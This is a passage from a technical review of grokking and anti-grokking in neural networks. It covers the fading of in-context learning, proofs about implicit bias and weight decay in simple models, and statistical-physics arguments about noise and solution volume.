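The effect of network size is less clear. In the 2023 experiments, wider networks lost in-context learning more gradually. In the Markov task, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference appeared. Extra width can reduce competition for capacity, but it also makes memorizing easier, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the task.

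### Fading in a gradient-flow model

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, derive the fading from gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their network classifies random vectors with two possible labels, and the prompt always includes a labeled copy of the query. They assume that an attention head performs in-context learning, that an MLP memorizes labels, and that the two outputs simply add up. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is approximately

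L ≈ c·e^(−w) + (λ/2)·w²

Here w is the strength of the attention head's output and λ is the weight decay on it. The factor c equals 1 when the MLP contributes nothing and falls toward 0 as it memorizes. The loss is lowest where w·e^w = c/λ. With λ = 0.001, the value in their simulation, the strength changes as follows:

| c | Best value of w | Odds the head gives the correct label |
|---|---|---|
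| 1 | 5.2 | 190 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 1.1 to 1 |

As memorization takes over from in-context learning, the benefit of a strong attention head no longer outweighs its penalty. The process is slow because the factor e^(−w) also shrinks the gradients that drive memorization. At w = 5.2, these gradients are about 190 times smaller than they would be without in-context learning.

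If the attention head has no weight decay, w keeps growing and in-context learning does not fade in this model. That seems to contradict the 2023 experiments, where it faded without weight decay and a penalty preserved it. Part of the difference is where the decay acts, since decay on the attention layers alone did not preserve in-context learning in 2023 either. Exact copies in the prompt probably matter too, because they also made in-context learning persist in the 2025 experiments. Nguyen and Reddy also treat the two parts as independent, which excludes the competition within the first layer. Their account therefore explains one way in-context learning can fade, but not the original observation.

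### Fit against complexity

If memorizing fits the training data better, why does a network learn the general strategy first? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, attribute this to a bias toward simple solutions. They treat the network as a mixture of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, with log-odds in favor of memorizing of

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C

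where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. For each setting, they fitted only three numbers: α, γ and an exponent β inside C. The formula matched the outputs of transformers closely on three kinds of task, with an R² of 0.97 for linear regression, for example.

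C stays fixed while the first term grows, so any lasting advantage in fit eventually outweighs C. The two predictors are equally likely at N* = (C/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, halving ΔL would make in-context learning last four times as long. Adding tasks to the training set raises C and shrinks ΔL, so the time before in-context learning fades grows faster than the number of tasks. Observed times mostly followed this prediction, except for the last two.

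Unlike the built-in bias toward simplicity, weight decay adds a penalty to the average loss, and the relative weight of this penalty does not shrink as training continues. This may be why weight decay can preserve in-context learning throughout a run, while the built-in bias only delays its fading.

It is unsettled whether enough variety in the training data can also make the general strategy permanent. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find two thresholds in the number of chains for the Markov task. Below about 94 chains, the network memorizes before it can learn to count pairs. Between 94 and about 7,000, it learns to count pairs and later memorizes. The time between the two grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it should be four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. They hypothesize that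 above 7,000 chains, the network lacks the capacity to store them and generalizes indefinitely.

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. It is also based on when the training loss first falls below the lowest loss that counting can achieve, which marks the start of memorization rather than the end of generalization. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing even when trained on many tasks. On their account, the general strategy lasts indefinitely only if memorizing fits the data no better.

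### Fading without competing circuits

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that the same rise and fall can occur in models that cannot form circuits. They study kernel regression, which only combines fixed features. Each prompt contains examples of a linear relationship, y = β·x plus noise, and the model must predict y for a new x. The coefficients β come from a limited set of training tasks.

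The kernel learns simple parts of the memorizing solution before complicated ones. It first learns the average of the training tasks, then a cubic term, roughly the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x) over the examples in the prompt, which gives nearly the right answer for any β. Terms of higher degree then pull the prediction toward the nearest training task. In this account, the general strategy is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, and the kernel loses it because it fits the training distribution more completely.

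The higher terms depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution, for instance in its kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% delayed memorization, and with no kurtosis the network kept generalizing for the entire run. The number of tasks was the same each time, so variety measured by count cannot explain the difference. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues probably can't either, because storing 256 tasks should take about as much information whatever their kurtosis. Memorization seems to depend on how hard its advantage is to learn as well as on the size of that advantage.

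The circuit evidence is still relevant because the kernel theory covers only linear regression, and in the image task the first-layer heads demonstrably changed their behavior.

### How far the comparison with grokking goes

The 2023 paper calls the fading of in-context learning "the opposite" of grokking because a less general solution replaces a more general one. As in grokking, the change comes long after the network starts performing well on its training data, and regularization affects which solution lasts. The closest parallel is in the Markov experiments, where networks trained on a moderate number of chains began with retrieval, moved to inference, and then slowly returned to retrieval.

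But in-context learning usually appears without a long period of memorization before it. In anti-grokking, accuracy falls on test examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. When in-context learning fades, however, accuracy on new prompts of the training type can stay at 100% or keep improving, and the loss appears only on prompts with new labels or new chains. A stability test that used an ordinary held-out set would therefore miss this loss.

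The cause of the fading may not apply to modular addition either. In-context learning fades because another strategy fits the training distribution better. In modular addition, a lookup table doesn't fit better than the rule, which already gets every training pair right, and the network can lower the loss further just by enlarging its outputs. A table can still replace the rule through ungrokking, but only when the training set is small. The in-context learning experiments therefore give little reason to expect a network trained on plenty of addition pairs to lose the rule.

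## Proofs about where training ends in simple models

A proof can establish that a solution stays stable indefinitely, which an experiment of finite length cannot do, but only for models simple enough to analyze. Four papers prove results about where training takes such a model after it has fitted its data. In some cases the model stays at the generalizing solution permanently, while in others training passes through it and ends at a worse solution. Weight decay can cause the second outcome.

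### An early bias and a late bias

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data. A training procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of perfect fit rather than another. Lyu and colleagues prove that this bias can change partway through a run. They multiply a fixed set of starting weights by a large factor A and apply a small weight decay λ. Until about time (log A)/λ, the network acts like a linear classifier on fixed features (a kernel classifier). Soon afterward, it moves toward a solution with a large margin relative to its weight norm, where the margin is the smallest amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's on any training example.

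With A = 100 and λ = 0.001, the change comes after ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 units of time. Halving λ doubles this to about 9,200, while doubling A raises it only to about 5,300. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent, so at a learning rate of 0.01, 4,600 units is about 460,000 steps. The formula has the same form as the rough estimate in *Omnigrok* of how long decay takes to shrink a large starting norm to a smaller one.

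The proof applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^k for some fixed k. A two-layer ReLU network without constant terms has k = 2. In the early phase, decay shortens the weight vector but the data barely turn it, so the weights stay close to A·e^(−λt) times their starting direction. The theorem also assumes that the output starts at zero for every input. A small turn δ then changes the output by roughly

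(A·e^(−λt))^k · (g·δ)

where g is the gradient of the output at the starting direction. The entries of g are the fixed features. For k = 2 and the numbers above, the factor in front is 10,000 at the start, 100 at time 2,300 and 1 at time 4,600. While it is large, a tiny turn is enough to fit the training data and the features stay the same. Once it approaches 1, fitting the data takes a large turn, which changes the features.

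The late solution comes from a different problem, which is to minimize the weight norm while keeping a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The theorem shows that, as A goes to infinity, the weights at some moment shortly after (log A)/λ point toward a stationary point of this problem. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but the problem is not convex, so it may not be the best solution. The theorem does not cover later moments, so it proves that the weights leave the early solution but not that they stay at the late one.

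Lyu and colleagues do follow training to its end for one task, filling in the missing entries of a matrix with a simple (low-rank) structure, with squared error as the loss. The early solution fits the known entries and puts zero everywhere else. With enough known entries and a slightly randomized start, gradient flow converges with high probability to a matrix close to the true one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as √λ. The convergence result covers all late times, so the generalizing solution is permanent for this task.

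A matching experiment ran gradient descent on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table. Gradient descent fitted these entries in about ten steps, and the test loss dropped sharply after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps for these settings, about a quarter of the observed number. That error is reasonable, since the theorem is for large A and the experiment used A = 10.

### Grokking and misgrokking from the same theorem

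The diagonal linear network shows why the change of bias can help on one dataset and hurt on another. It outputs Σ(u_k² − v_k²)·x_k, so it is a linear classifier with weights w_k = u_k² − v_k². Every u_k and v_k starts at A.

In the early phase, a small move to u_k = A + δ_k and v_k = A − δ_k gives w_k = 4Aδ_k. The squared distance the network moves is therefore proportional to Σw_k², and the shortest move that fits the data gives the w with the smallest sum of squares. In the late phase, weight decay penalizes Σ(u_k² + v_k²). For a given w_k, u_k² + v_k² is smallest when either u_k or v_k is zero, where it equals |w_k|. The late solution therefore has a small sum of absolute values, which favors a few large weights over many small ones.

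Take a single invented training example, x = (1, 2/3), on which the output must reach 1:

| Phase | Weights w | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.69, 0.46) | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Late | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Both solutions fit the example exactly. The late solution is better if the true rule uses only the first coordinate, and the early one is better if the rule uses both coordinates about equally.

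To show grokking, Lyu and colleagues trained a network on 256 examples. Each example had 100,000 coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and its label depended on only three of them. Ignoring constant factors, standard bounds require about 300,000 examples under the early bias and about 100 under the late one. The network fitted the training data quickly but generalized poorly at first, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

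The misgrokking experiment used 32 examples from two classes, with a gap of 25 between them along a random direction and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random direction spreads the gap thinly over all the coordinates. In 100,000 dimensions, for example, half the gap would come to only about 0.04 in a typical coordinate, far less than the noise. The early solution adds up these weak signals, and the network reached 100% test accuracy. The late solution relies on a few coordinates and loses most of the signal, and test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about what guessing would give.

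In this case, the theorem proves that the bias changes, but the fall in accuracy is an experimental result. Weight decay caused that fall, although it seems to have prevented one in the MNIST experiments. Weaker decay would only have delayed the fall, because the time at which the bias changes is proportional to 1/λ.

Modular addition probably belongs with the first dataset. The circuit efficiency theory assumes that the general rule needs less weight norm than memorizing to produce the same outputs. If so, the rule also has a larger margin relative to its norm, and the late bias favors it. On this view, a network with plenty of training pairs should not misgrok, but one with too few should ungrok, because memorizing then has the larger margin.

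### Too much weight decay, and none at all

Lyu and colleagues also varied the weight decay of a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Stronger decay made test accuracy jump earlier, but only up to a fairly small threshold, above which training accuracy eventually collapsed.

A simple calculation shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose that a solution produces a margin of m when its squared norm is 1. In a network with k = 2, a squared norm of s then produces a margin of ms. For two classes, the penalized loss is

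log(1 + e^(−ms)) + λs/2

If λ is below m, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(2m/λ − 1). If λ is m or more, the loss is lowest when every weight is zero. With m = 0.01, the best margin is 5.3 at λ = 0.0001, 2.9 at λ = 0.001 and 1.1 at λ = 0.005. When λ is 0.01 or more, the best margin is zero, and the network's output does not favor any answer.

This kind of collapse differs from a return to memorization. A memorizing solution with a smaller m disappears at a lower λ than the rule does, so increasing the decay cannot favor memorizing. Training and test accuracy fall together, as they did when Doshi and colleagues used a decay strength of 20. In deeper homogeneous networks, the collapsed state is an attractor for any positive decay. With k = 3, the benefit of small weights grows as the cube of their norm, but the penalty grows as the square, so near zero the penalty is always larger. A network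 that starts from large weights can fit its data and even generalize before it reaches that state.

Without any weight decay, the same network still ended with perfect generalization under plain full-batch gradient descent, but it took far longer. Lyu and colleagues sped up the run by raising the learning rate in proportion to 1/loss, and measured time as the sum of the learning rates. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between times of 10^100 and 10^10,000. With weight decay, the jump came after about 10^7 steps.

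Earlier theorems help explain this result. Even without weight decay, gradient flow on a homogeneous network that fits its data converges in direction to a stationary point of the same margin problem. Weight decay mainly determines how long this takes, so its absence is not enough to explain anti-grokking.

However, no ordinary run could follow this path to its end. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, so Softmax Collapse would set in long before time 10^100, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The result therefore describes exact gradient descent better than it describes actual training runs.

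### A threshold set by the amount of data

Training can also end in overfitting without weight decay if the data constrain the model too little. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) analyzes a linear classifier with a weight vector S and a constant term b. The N training points are drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian centered at the origin, and all have the same label. The classifier assigns that label to a point x when S·x + b is negative.

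The correct rule is to give the same answer everywhere. The problem is equivalent to separating two classes that differ along one axis and have noise in all the others, so the classifier has to learn to ignore the noise. Its test accuracy is Φ(|b|/(σ‖S‖)), where b is negative, σ is the spread of the cloud and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Perfect accuracy therefore requires |b|/‖S‖ to grow without limit.

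Whether it does so depends on whether the training points are separable from the origin, meaning that they all lie on one side of some plane through it. If they are, S alone can classify them, and gradient flow keeps enlarging S and b together. Accuracy levels off at Φ(1/(σM)), where M is the margin of the best such plane. This limit is 84% when σM is 1 and 69% when σM is 2. If no such plane exists, enlarging S in any direction eventually raises the loss on some point. S then settles at a finite value while |b| keeps growing, and accuracy approaches 100%.

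For a cloud that is symmetric around the origin, a theorem by Wendel gives the probability that N points are separable:

P = (1/2^(N−1)) · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

In a plane, this simplifies to N/2^(N−1). Four points lie on one side of some line through the origin with probability 4/8, or 0.5, and ten points with probability 10/512, or about 0.02. The transition sharpens as N and d grow. At d/N = 0.45, the probability is about 16% with 100 points and 0.08% with 1,000. In the limit of large N and d, training almost surely ends in overfitting if d/N is above 1/2 and in generalization if it is below.

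Generalization is slow just below the boundary because S settles at a very large value, and b takes a long time to outgrow it. Using a simplified model with only two training points, Beck and colleagues estimate that reaching a given test loss takes roughly exp(½·ln²(1 − 2d/N)) times as long as reaching the same training loss. This factor is about 14 at d/N = 0.45 and about 40,000 at 0.495. Someone who stops a run early could easily mistake this slow generalization for permanent overfitting.

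Test accuracy in this model can also rise and then fall. Beck and colleagues note that the starting values of S and b affect whether the test curves move in one direction only. Their exact solution for one dimension provides a clear case. Put both training points at −1, set σ and the learning rate to 1, and start from S = −3 and b = −1. The sum S + b then stays at −4 throughout training:

| Time | S | b | Training points | Test accuracy |
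|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | Both wrong | 63% |
| 0.4 | −2 | −2 | On the boundary | 84% |
| 27 | 0 | −4 | Both right | 100% |
| 81,000 | 4 | −8 | Both right | 97.7% |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 16 | −20 | Both right | 89% |
| Limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | Both right | 84% |

Test accuracy improves after the classifier fits its data, reaches 100%, and then declines while training accuracy stays perfect. This resembles anti-grokking, although the model uses neither Adam nor weight decay and the early rise is modest. The effect depends on the initial values of S and b. When both start at 0, test accuracy in the same example is 84% from the first step onward.

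The fall is permanent only because the two points are separable from the origin. With inseparable data, accuracy might dip for a while but would always end at 100%. The model shows how a late decline can depend on the amount of data, as ungrokking does, without any change in the data during training.

When the two classes also vary along the axis that distinguishes them, Beck and colleagues find that accuracy levels off below 100% and the test loss starts to grow without limit. The outputs keep growing, so each remaining error adds more to the loss. A rising test loss late in training is therefore weak evidence that a network is losing its solution.

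### Drifting toward the smallest weights

The theorem by Lyu and colleagues requires a very large initial weight norm. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, drop this requirement and follow training for longer. They consider any sufficiently smooth loss for which gradient flow without weight decay stays bounded, and let the weight decay strength λ approach zero. Training first follows nearly the same path as it would without decay and typically reaches a set of weights that fit the training data perfectly. At times of order 1/λ, the weights begin to drift within this set. Weight decay pulls them toward zero, the training loss cancels any part of that pull that would spoil the fit, and the rest reduces the weight norm.

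Under this account, if the path along the valley leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, then for small enough λ the weights stay near that point forever. Such a point is an attractor, at least under gradient flow. In a matrix completion experiment with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, the model fitted the known half of the entries by time 1. By time 10,000 it had drifted to the true matrix, and all but three of its singular values (the strengths of its independent patterns) had decayed toward zero.

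Boursier and colleagues point out that their result concerns optimization and does not by itself imply a better test loss. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. Starting from (5, 1), training moves quickly to the nearest perfect fit, (3, −1). Weight decay then carries the weights along the line

(1, 1) + (2, −2)·e^(−λt)

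toward (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest norm. If the true weights are (2, 0) and the test inputs are independent with variance 1, the squared test error falls from 2 to 0 at time 0.69/λ. It then climbs back to 2. The model passes through the correct rule and leaves it, with a perfect fit to unchanged data throughout. The final point is stable, but the generalizing solution is not.

More data can rule out this outcome. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves all the stages of grokking for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The proof assumes that some linear rule produces every label exactly and that training uses ordinary gradient descent with a finite learning rate. With enough examples and small enough weight decay, the test error is, with high probability, below any chosen value ε at all sufficiently late steps. Experiments test for the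 same kind of stability, but only up to their last step. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε².

The proof splits the weights into a part that lies in the directions spanned by the training examples and a part that lies outside them. The training examples act only on the first part, which converges quickly. The second part has no effect on the training loss, so its random starting values only shrink, by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. This part adds noise to every prediction on new data until it has shrunk enough, so the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/λ.

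With 1,000 features, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Reducing λ to 0.00001 raises that minimum to 120,000 steps. When Xu and colleagues varied the settings, the measured times followed the predicted pattern.

These runs test the timing better than they test learning, because a model that always answered zero would have a test error below the threshold of 0.01. The true rule has a weight vector of length 1 and each feature has a variance of 1/1,000, so the correct answers have a mean square of 0.001, which is also the test error of always answering zero. The theorem avoids this problem because, with enough examples, ε can be far smaller than that error.

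### Conditions of real training that the proofs omit

None of these theorems covers a transformer that learns modular addition. The homogeneity assumption excludes softmax attention, and Lyu et al. and Boursier et al. make smoothness assumptions that exclude ReLU units. The exclusion of ReLU units may matter little, since both groups saw the predicted behavior in experiments with ReLU networks. The proof by Boursier et al. also excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because the weights of such classifiers grow forever without weight decay.

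Xu and colleagues describe a closer attempt by Mohamadi and colleagues (2024), who analyze modular addition in two-layer networks with squared activations but do not prove that gradient descent reaches a small-norm solution that generalizes. For trained networks more generally, Xu and colleagues list a complete proof of grokking as an open problem. Even when the correct output is always zero and only the hidden layer learns, they could not prove that poor generalization persists.

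Another gap is that the theorem by Lyu and colleagues is proved in the limits of large A and small λ. If their formula applied to AdamW, it would put the change of bias at about 416,000 steps for the MNIST control run with weight decay. The run lasted 24 times as long, far beyond the short window that the theorem describes.

Gradient flow can never raise the penalized loss, so proofs that assume it also exclude the slingshots and the periodic breakdowns of normalized networks that occur in real runs. The ridge regression proof uses finite steps but still excludes these instabilities, because it requires a learning rate small enough for stable descent.

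Adam is probably the most important omission from these proofs for anti-grokking. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression tasks without weight decay. Yet Prakash and Martin trained their main MNIST network on squared error without weight decay, and it grokked before it lost accuracy. If the statement is right for gradient flow, something absent from gradient flow must have moved that network first toward the generalizing solution and then away from it. Adam and minibatch noise are the obvious candidates. Training from the same starting weights with plain full-batch gradient descent would remove both.

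Xu and colleagues warn that their methods fail to find settings that produce grokking when no rule the model can represent fits the labels exactly, and that very small weight decay may then prevent generalization entirely. The theory therefore cannot yet predict how wrong labels would affect a grokked network.

Label noise that changes at every step is easier to analyze because it produces the slow drift among perfect fits that Li and colleagues described. Lyu and colleagues restate a theorem for a diagonal linear network trained on squared error with such noise and no weight decay. For small learning rates, the test error is still large when the drift begins but approaches zero as the drift continues. The true rule in this theorem uses only a few coordinates, and the drift favors such rules.

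## Statistical-physics arguments about noise and the number of solutions

Arguments from statistical physics start with the noise in training, which most proofs about where training ends leave out. If random disturbances keep moving a network among the weight settings that fit its data, the network should spend most of its time where those settings are most plentiful. If far more of them generalize than memorize, the network should end up generalizing and mostly stay that way.

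In this analogy, the energy E is the training loss, and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. A state is the set of weight settings that fit a description, such as "low training loss and high test accuracy", and its entropy S is the logarithm of that set's volume. The free energy is F = E − T·S. At equilibrium, when the share of time spent in each state has settled, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−F/T), which equals its volume times e^(−E/T).

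Suppose that the memorizing and generalizing states have the same loss and that the generalizing state has 1,000 times the volume. At equilibrium, the network generalizes 1,000/1,001 of the time, or about 99.9%. If the memorizing state's loss is 10T lower, the odds of generalizing become 1,000·e^(−10), or about 0.045 to 1, and the network generalizes only about 4% of the time. Volume determines the outcome only when the difference in loss is small relative to the noise.

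Even at equilibrium, the network sometimes leaves the larger state. As in a chemical reaction, the rate of leaving depends on the free energy needed to reach the top of the barrier. The top is the same in both directions, so if the two states have equal loss, the network leaves the smaller one at 1,000 times the rate it leaves the larger one. If it generalizes for ten million steps at a time on average, its lapses should last about 10,000 steps on average.

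### Whether generalizing solutions are more common

A short calculation shows why most weight settings that fit the training data might also generalize. Suppose that a fraction p of all weight settings computes the true rule. A setting that gets at least 10% of inputs wrong fits m random training examples with probability at most 0.9^m, so on average such settings fill at most 0.9^m of the total volume. If p is 2^(−1000), this bound equals p at about 6,600 examples. With another hundred examples, p is nearly 40,000 times the bound. With too few examples, the bound is larger than p, and the calculation doesn't show that most fitting settings generalize. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves an explicit generalization bound for typical networks that fit their data, when a narrow network generated the labels.

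Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how common good solutions are among image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They counted the networks that classify every training image correctly, grouped them by test accuracy, and compared the most common accuracy with the result of gradient-based training. For their basic network on MNIST, they found:

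| Training images | Most common test accuracy | Full-batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap narrows with more data, but typical solutions remain worse than trained ones. A network that drifted toward typical solutions on a small image dataset would therefore lose accuracy. This could explain the slight fall in Prakash and Martin's MNIST run with weight decay. It probably cannot explain the fall to 50% without weight decay, since typical solutions reach 75% with 600 images and Prakash and Martin used 1,000. The comparison is rough because their network had a different design and continuous weights.

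### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

In modular arithmetic, the most common solutions do better than those found by training. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues on three tasks modulo 67, using half of the 4,489 input pairs for training. The network groks x + y easily and x² + y with more difficulty, but never learns x³ + xy² + y.

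Random guessing would almost never find weights with a low loss, so Zhang and colleagues used Wang–Landau sampling. This method moves the weights with random kicks and keeps a running entropy estimate for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the method pushes the weights toward combinations with lower estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the entropy up to a constant. The addition task took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 hours on a graphics card. They kept the volume of weight space finite by confining the weights to a range that covers the values reached in normal training. In a second experiment, they fixed the weight norm at 30.

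On the two learnable tasks, the highest-entropy states at low training loss generalized, and did so better than networks trained with AdamW to the same loss. On the third task, neither generalized. Entropy did not dip between the memorizing and generalizing states, so there was no entropy barrier between them, and there was no loss barrier either. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject an earlier account of grokking as a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. They acknowledge that the earlier work used different networks and data.

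One paper compares grokking to the way a glass forms. When a liquid cools too quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then rearrange very slowly. Similarly, the optimizer lowers the training loss so fast that the network gets stuck memorizing, and the small gradients that remain move it only slowly toward equilibrium. With the norm fixed at 30, grokking largely disappears and training stays close to the equilibrium curve.

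If entropy rises all the way to the generalizing state, noise is unlikely to move a network back out of it. But the entropy map describes networks only by their loss and accuracy. Weight settings that match on both can be far apart, and the map would not show a barrier between them. It also leaves out weights beyond the normal range, such as the extreme first-layer weight in the collapsed MNIST network.

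However, large weights do not rule out generalization. Zhang and colleagues built an experimental optimizer, WanD, designed to find high-entropy states using only the training loss. A model trained with WanD and no weight decay generalized on addition after about 2,000 steps, while its weight norm rose to about 175. They report that WanD is unstable near generalization, so this result provides little evidence about how long the solution lasts.

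### Slow movement is not equilibrium

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this slowing directly in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They trained the same kind of transformer on x² + y modulo 67 for 10,000 full-batch steps. The distance the weights moved in 20 steps fell from about 1 to 0.01 by the time the network had memorized its data, and to about 0.0001 by the end of training. After generalization, copies of the network given different tiny random kicks drifted apart slightly but stayed in one basin, a region around a single solution.

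This confinement is consistent with a stable solution, but the memorizing network also moved very little before it generalized. The AdamW runs generalized at about step 3,000 and lasted only about three times that long. Chan and colleagues shortened the delay to about 650 steps by randomly swapping 1% of the weights within a layer whenever the network's path became too straight. Strong random noise also sped up grokking. Applying the same disturbances for millions of steps after generalization would test whether the solution withstands them.

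A network with perfect test accuracy can still be far from equilibrium. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks for addition modulo 67, one produced by AdamW and the other by Wang–Landau sampling. Both had a weight norm of 30 and a test accuracy of 100%. The experimenters then trained each network on all the original examples plus 500 written in new symbols, until it had memorized the new ones.

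| Added examples | Test accuracy on the old task, AdamW network | Same, equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | About 75% | About 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | About 84% | Above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | About 97% | About 100% |

The AdamW network kept 100% accuracy on the original training pairs throughout but lost much of its generalization, as in anti-grokking, though here only because the data changed. The random labels did not contradict the addition rule because they involved new symbols.

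The result fits the idea that a solution with more volume around it can absorb larger changes. The equilibrium network kept more of its accuracy even though its weights generally turned further from their original directions. The singular values of its attention and MLP weights were also more evenly spread, which may have left more room for new information. However, the experiment used only one starting network of each kind, with ten random seeds for the later training. The AdamW network had trained for only 120 steps, and a network trained for much longer might be closer to equilibrium.

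### Escape over a barrier

To test their idea that grokking is a noise-driven escape over a barrier, Ersoy and Wiesner used a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. They first trained it with a strong weight penalty, which trapped it in a state where it had learned only one feature, and then lowered the penalty. Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, but the trapped network learned the second feature only after about 5,500 epochs, in an abrupt change.

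Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, as their escape law predicts. If the barrier is five times the effective temperature, halving the learning rate makes the average escape time about 150 times as long. If a barrier also protects a generalizing solution, the solution's lifetime should be just as sensitive to the batch size and learning rate.

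The model is a linear network, which can't fit the random noise in its training examples, so its training error levels off above zero. Because it can't memorize the examples, it can't show a return to memorization. With only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell close to it. This resembles the delay in grokking, but the network never reached the perfect fit to the training data that usually comes before the delay.

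Whether the state after the escape would last is also unclear. For the weaker feature, the penalized loss in their model is

½(s − 0.8)² + (3β/2)·s^(2/3)

where s is how strongly the network has learned the feature and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.32, the value given for the main experiments, this loss is 0.320 when the feature is missing, 0.348 at the top of the barrier and 0.340 when the network has learned it. The learned state becomes the lower one only when β is below about 0.295. Ersoy and Wiesner call it the global minimum at 0.32, but by this formula it is another metastable state. The paper also gives β as 0.03 in one place, where the learned state would clearly be lower.

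Minibatch noise cannot be necessary for grokking, since Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked under full-batch training, which has none. Escape over a single barrier explains the MNIST collapse poorly. Waiting times for such an escape vary widely, and in ten runs the longest would typically be about thirty times the shortest. But Prakash and Martin describe the variation in onset as modest, and test accuracy declined over millions of steps instead of dropping at once. A long series of small barriers could produce a smoother decline.

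### Measured complexity after generalization

In singular learning theory, the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^c as ε decreases. The exponent c is called the local learning coefficient, and a smaller value means a simpler solution with more nearby weight settings that fit almost as well. In Bayesian learning, which weights every setting by how well it fits the data, the odds in favor of the simpler of two solutions with equal training loss are roughly n raised to the difference in their coefficients, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

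*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) estimated the coefficient during training for two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53. The average over 100 random starts peaked before generalization and fell as test accuracy rose. It kept falling after training and test accuracy had leveled off, then reached a plateau. The networks therefore showed no sign of returning to a more complex solution during these runs.

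The curvature of the loss began to rise during the same late period. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. But with SGD or AdamW, their settings would shrink the weights by only one part in a billion per step, so something else may have driven the change.

Their formulas do not explain the fall in complexity. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, they give a coefficient of at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one, the opposite of the order needed to explain the fall. The first formula assumes a frozen first layer, so it includes fewer adjustable weights. The second gives only a reference value, and a structured solution may fall below it. Cullen and colleagues also leave open how the Bayesian preference relates to the path that SGD takes.

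### From "most common" to "stable"

Even if a kind of solution is common, an optimizer may not stay there. Volume and loss determine the equilibrium probabilities of solutions only if the noise has suitable properties, such as equal strength in every direction and a constant temperature. But minibatch noise fades as the network fits its examples, and Adam rescales each weight's steps separately. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) samples solutions without SGD because SGD may favor particular parts of the low-loss region. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds less volume around networks that overfit than around those that generalize, as the volume argument requires. But it also finds that this volume shrinks during training, so training does not simply move toward larger volumes.

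Without weight decay, there may be no equilibrium. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, so the settings that fit the data extend to infinity. Doubling the radius of a ball in N dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^N, and N is about 199,000 for the MNIST network. Far more of the space therefore lies farther out, and noise can keep moving the weights outward. An L2 penalty prevents this by making large weights exponentially unlikely. AdamW's decay also limits the weights, but the resulting long-run distribution need not be proportional to volume.

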